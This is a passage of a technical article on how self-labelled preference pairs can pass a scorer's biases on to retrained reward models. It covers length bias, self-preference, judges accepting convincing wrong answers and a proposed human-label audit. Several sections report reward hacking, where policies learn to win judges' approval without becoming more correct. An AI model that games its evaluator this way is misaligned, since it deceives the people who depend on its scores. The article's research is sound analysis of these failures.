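| N | Chosen answer is better | Chosen answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 65% |
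| 4 | 97% | 76% |
| 16 | over 99% | 89% |
| 64 | over 99% | 95% |

At N = 64 almost every label is correct, but a model that only counted words would reproduce 95% of them. Length predicts the label almost as well as quality does, so the pairs provide little evidence about which of the two matters. As in the earlier example of a length-biased scorer, a retrained model that measures quality as well as the scorer does will end up giving quality and length the same weights as the scorer. It will pick the longer of two random answers 65% of the time.

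The preference gets stronger if the retrained model is worse at recognising quality, perhaps because it is smaller. Suppose its own estimate of quality has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, while it can measure length perfectly. The best it can do to predict the scorer's ratings is

0.7 × estimated quality + 0.5 × length

Retraining has made the model more biased toward length, even though it copies the scorer as closely as it can. Length now has 71% as much weight as quality, up from 50%, and the model picks the longer of two random answers 70% of the time.

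In real answers, extra length often adds useful information, so some preference for length is justified. Only a preference stronger than people's own counts as bias.

### Longer answers under self-rewarding

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the average answer to the AlpacaEval questions grew from 1,092 characters in round 1 to 1,552 in round 2 and 2,552 in round 3. Nothing in the procedure limited length. The team notes that the growth may have contributed to the higher win rates, and that the loop might allow reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better.

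The growth doesn't prove that the judge was biased, since the later answers may have needed to be longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes such growth to the judge's preference for long answers. Its length rule, meant to counter that preference, favours short winners and takes the longest of the low-graded answers as the loser. With this rule, answers from the plain self-rewarding loop stayed between 1,940 and 2,005 characters for four rounds. The comparison with Yuan and colleagues is loose, because this was a different model and its answers were already 1,943 characters long at the start.

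Switching the rule off for only the fourth round gives a closer comparison. Without it, answers averaged 2,063 characters instead of 2,005 in the plain loop, and 2,212 instead of 2,003 with meta-rewarding. These effects are modest, but they come from a single round.

All of these figures describe what the policy wrote. Neither team reports whether the judge's liking for length had grown too.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

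A policy can also learn to satisfy a judge in ways that are harder to see than length. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with an answer key. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each question and judged them without the key. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by turning off its step-by-step reasoning.

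After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, rose from 65% to 91%.

These figures show why the training failed. Before it began, the judge accepted nearly all the correct answers, but wrong answers were so common that about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most of the chosen answers in the training pairs were therefore probably wrong too. When Zhou chose the pairs with the answer key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

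Zhou also had the original judge, with its weights frozen, score the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were well laid out but had arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than the ones it accepted before, so a check for length bias alone would have missed the change.

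The setting made the failure unusually likely. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when the policy is rarely wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 84% and the gap was only nine points. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the false-positive rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

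Zhou trained a policy and did not retrain a separate reward model. Another experiment comes closer to best-versus-worst selection because it involves no training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge chose its favourite of the 16, the difference was 59 points. The chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, barely more than the 27% for a single program.

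Unlike the rare exploits considered earlier, these convincing wrong answers were common. Each one the judge chose would have become the preferred answer in a training pair. Even with a correct label, such a pair would train the reward model to give high scores to programs that don't work.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Some models prefer their own writing, and about as many prefer other models' writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. A strong judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so they compared only answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as about equal in quality. They counted how often a model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often the model picked a given answer when both came from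 other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, picking its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the weakest, picking its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%.

The measurement has two weaknesses. Two model judges decide which answers are of equal quality, although human experts agreed with their classification of answers as equal or unequal in 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of shared style preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them will choose its own answers more often than the baseline, even if it would rate anyone else's lists just as highly.

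Other researchers separate quality from self-preference differently. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses medical questions and compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that same answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores as the reference and finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama models rated their own too low for faithfulness. Controlling for length hardly changed these estimates, so self-preference isn't just length bias. The two Claude models had opposite results, which suggests that a developer should test the exact scorer it plans to use.

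Self-preference is less of a problem within best-versus-worst pairs because all N answers come from the same policy, so neither answer benefits from who wrote it. A scorer could still favour the answers most typical of its own style. The larger risk comes later, when the retrained model compares answers from different models or a judge from the same family grades the result.

### Measurements before and after retraining

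*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which trained a judge on verdicts about its own gradings, provides the most direct measurement. Besides its growing preference for higher grades, described earlier, the meta-judge became more biased towards whichever grading came first. The paper's measure of this bias rose from 44% to 68% after one round, and from 48% to 88% when the two gradings gave the same score.

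Both biases grew within one round, though neither is related to the quality of a grading. The same training also changed how the model wrote answers, so the model's own verdicts may not be the only cause. A reward model that outputs a single score has no position bias to strengthen.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict rests on unsound reasons, using judges that write out their reasons. In its example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it uses bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons and compared each judge's reasons with them.

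Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. This shows that a judge can become more accurate while relying more on the wrong features. The model didn't inherit this from a scorer, because the labels came from existing datasets, not from the judge.

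PairRM's decline on Chat Hard after training on its own labels may be another case, although nobody tested whether length caused it. The simplest measurement seems to be missing, namely how strongly a reward model prefers longer answers before and after training on best-versus-worst pairs.

### Adding human pairs

Pace and colleagues trained on equal numbers of human and self-labelled pairs. In the length example, this mix should work better when N is large. At N = 64, a model that ignored length would still agree with almost all of the scorer's labels, because the chosen answer is nearly always better. The human pairs can therefore reduce the weight on length without conflicting with the other labels. At N = 2, the same model would disagree with 15% of the scorer's labels, so the two sets of labels conflict.

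This argument assumes that the model can recognise quality and that the human pairs are free of the bias, but they often aren't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' preferences for superficial features to training data in which chosen and rejected answers differ in those features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that human annotators systematically reward flattery and that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in preference data. If the scorer learned its bias from human pairs, adding the same pairs again won't correct it.

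### Using a scorer from another family

Zhou's results suggest that using a scorer from a different model family, which should share fewer of the policy's habits, helps only partly. After a Qwen policy had trained on its own verdicts, a Llama judge accepted 57% of its wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed.

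Training with a Llama judge left a 40-point gap between acceptance and accuracy, compared with 61 points when the policy judged itself. Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

Many judges also favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about two points less than people did. Knowing a judge's model family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its length bias. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* replaced the model's own grades with those of Starling-RM-34B, a strong outside reward model. After one round, the length-corrected win rate was 24.6%, against 27.9% with the model's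 own grades, and the paper suggests that Starling's length bias may be the reason.

Changing how the judge works made a larger difference. Zhou told a judge to solve each problem itself before scoring, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. This only works if the question has an answer that can be matched and the judge can find it. In the coding test, the same change made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

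### Matching the lengths

A developer can pick the best and worst from answers of similar length, so that length can't predict the label. The retrained model then learns nothing about length from these pairs, not even to ignore it, so it will keep any length preference it already has or picks up from the human pairs.

Correcting the scorer is another option. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to estimate how much of a reward comes from length alone. When the corrected reward model labelled pairs for DPO, the chosen and rejected answers were noticeably closer in length than with other methods.

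Such corrections don't always carry over to new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried removing the length preference from existing reward models. For one based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the correction, while for others it stayed about the same.

Removing one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features, each of which carries some information about quality. If a correction stops a model from using one of them, training can make it rely more on the others. For example, a reward model trained on pairs matched for length can still learn to favor bold headings or a confident tone.

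### What a gain in accuracy proves

If the retrained model scores higher on human-labelled pairs, it agrees with people more often on those pairs, but its biases may not have shrunk. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs where the better answer is longer and 80% of pairs where it is shorter, and retraining changes these figures to 97% and 70%. If the better answer is longer in 70% of the benchmark's pairs, overall accuracy rises from 87% to 89%, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 points to 27.

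The gain also has to be larger than chance. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts. At an accuracy of 88%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 2,985) = 0.012

or about 1.2 percentage points either way. The self-taught evaluator's lead of 1.3 points over a judge trained on human labels is about this size. Testing two models on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, which gives a margin of two points at 75%. Its instruction-following part has only 160, so the margin there is nearly eight points. A larger benchmark would narrow these margins, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that its own labels share.

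### Referees with the same tastes

Win rates measure the policy's answers more directly, but the referee is usually another language model. The fourth round of the plain loop in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* shows how much its taste can matter. The team trained two versions, one with no length rule and one with a strict rule:

| Length rule | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
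|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| Strict | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |

Without the correction, the longer answers appear to be four points better. With it, they appear to be a point worse.

*reWordBench* (2025) checks for the same problem by keeping only pairs of answers that differ in length by at most three tokens. Its improved reward model still won, with win rates of 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. This check is easy and works for length, but a referee can share many other preferences with the scorer. That makes it hard to interpret West-of-N's second round, in which GPT-4's approval rose while agreement with human labels fell.

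### Do benchmark scores predict better policies?

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in Best-of-N selection, but they are much less predictive for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per question, with questions from seven test sets. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

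They then trained policies by reinforcement learning against 17 of the reward models. Very low-scoring reward models led to worse policies, but between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score made little difference to the policy, as long as the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts.

Other studies are less encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse policies after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers preferences that differ from person to person. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in Best-of-N selection and 0.37 with that in reinforcement learning, and the correlations were lower still for the two older benchmarks it tested.

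Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of a benchmark missing a flaw in a judge. They compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, by training the same policy against each. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved. The one trained against RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, code and instruction following. RRM-32B's reasoning was unsound for 37% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B.

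Across all the judges, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.92 for the share of verdicts with both the right answer and sound reasons. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only about seven judges, and a single collapsed policy can strongly affect them.

Their smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, shows where the damage can occur. Training it on correct verdicts alone raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. The table compares the policies trained against the judge before and after this improvement:

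| Test of the policy | Judge before training | Judge after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 35.0 | 30.3 |
| WildBench (chat) | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 52.8 | 55.0 |

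Scores fell on all five tests with answers that a program can check and rose on all three that language models grade. Chat may really have improved while reasoning got worse, but the same pattern would appear if the policy had learned to produce what model judges score highly. The average fell from 58.1 to 57.6, even though the judge's benchmark accuracy had risen by 6.5 points.

### An audit with 400 human labels

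A developer could check for inherited preferences by having people label 400 pairs of the policy's own answers. The labellers shouldn't see the scorer's choice or its ratings, the two answers should appear in random order, and "equally good" should be an option. Yang and colleagues estimate two to three minutes per judgement at $25 an hour, so having three people label every pair would cost $1,000 to $1,500, or somewhat more if long answers take longer to compare.

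The choice of pairs matters more than the number of pairs. Testing only on best-versus-worst pairs would measure how often the labels are right, but it could miss the bias completely. In the length example at N = 64, people would agree with almost every label, whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter. The bias shows up on random pairs, where the scorer is right 100% of the time when the better answer is longer but only 70% when it is shorter. For the retrained model with the weaker sense of quality, the figures are 89% and 50%.

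A sensible design would therefore use 200 best-versus-worst pairs and 200 random pairs from the same pools. The developer should include 100 best-versus-worst pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, since a simple random sample of 200 might contain only about ten. The developer should then give these 100 pairs less weight when estimating overall label accuracy, to match their small share of the training data.

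The scorer, the retrained model and a reward model trained only on the human data would each rate the 200 random pairs. For each model, the developer would calculate accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If the difference between these two accuracies is larger for the retrained model than for the model trained only on human data, the self-made pairs have probably added to the length bias. If it is also larger than the scorer's, retraining has strengthened the scorer's preference.

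People may like long answers too, so the right baseline for how often the model chooses the longer answer is how often the labellers did, not 50%. Pairs the labellers rated equally good are especially useful, because any consistent preference for length there comes from the model.

With about 100 random pairs in each group, the audit would easily detect a 30-point difference like the one in the example, but it could miss a difference of less than about 11 points. Labelling more random pairs would make smaller differences detectable. The same labels can be used to test for other suspected preferences, such as for headings, lists or flattery, by splitting the results by that feature instead of length. This only tests for preferences that someone thinks to check, but reading the pairs on which the model and the labellers disagree may suggest others.

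The audit pairs have to stay out of the training data, or the retrained model could learn their labels. If the audit finds a problem, a larger set of human labels on the policy's current answers could help correct it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a way to find the training labels responsible by estimating how much each training pair influenced the reward model's behaviour. The researchers flipped about 980 of 15,000 human labels to favour longer answers, then tried to find the flipped labels with this method. For self-made pairs, where one scorer supplies every label, correcting the scorer may be simpler than searching for its individual mistakes.
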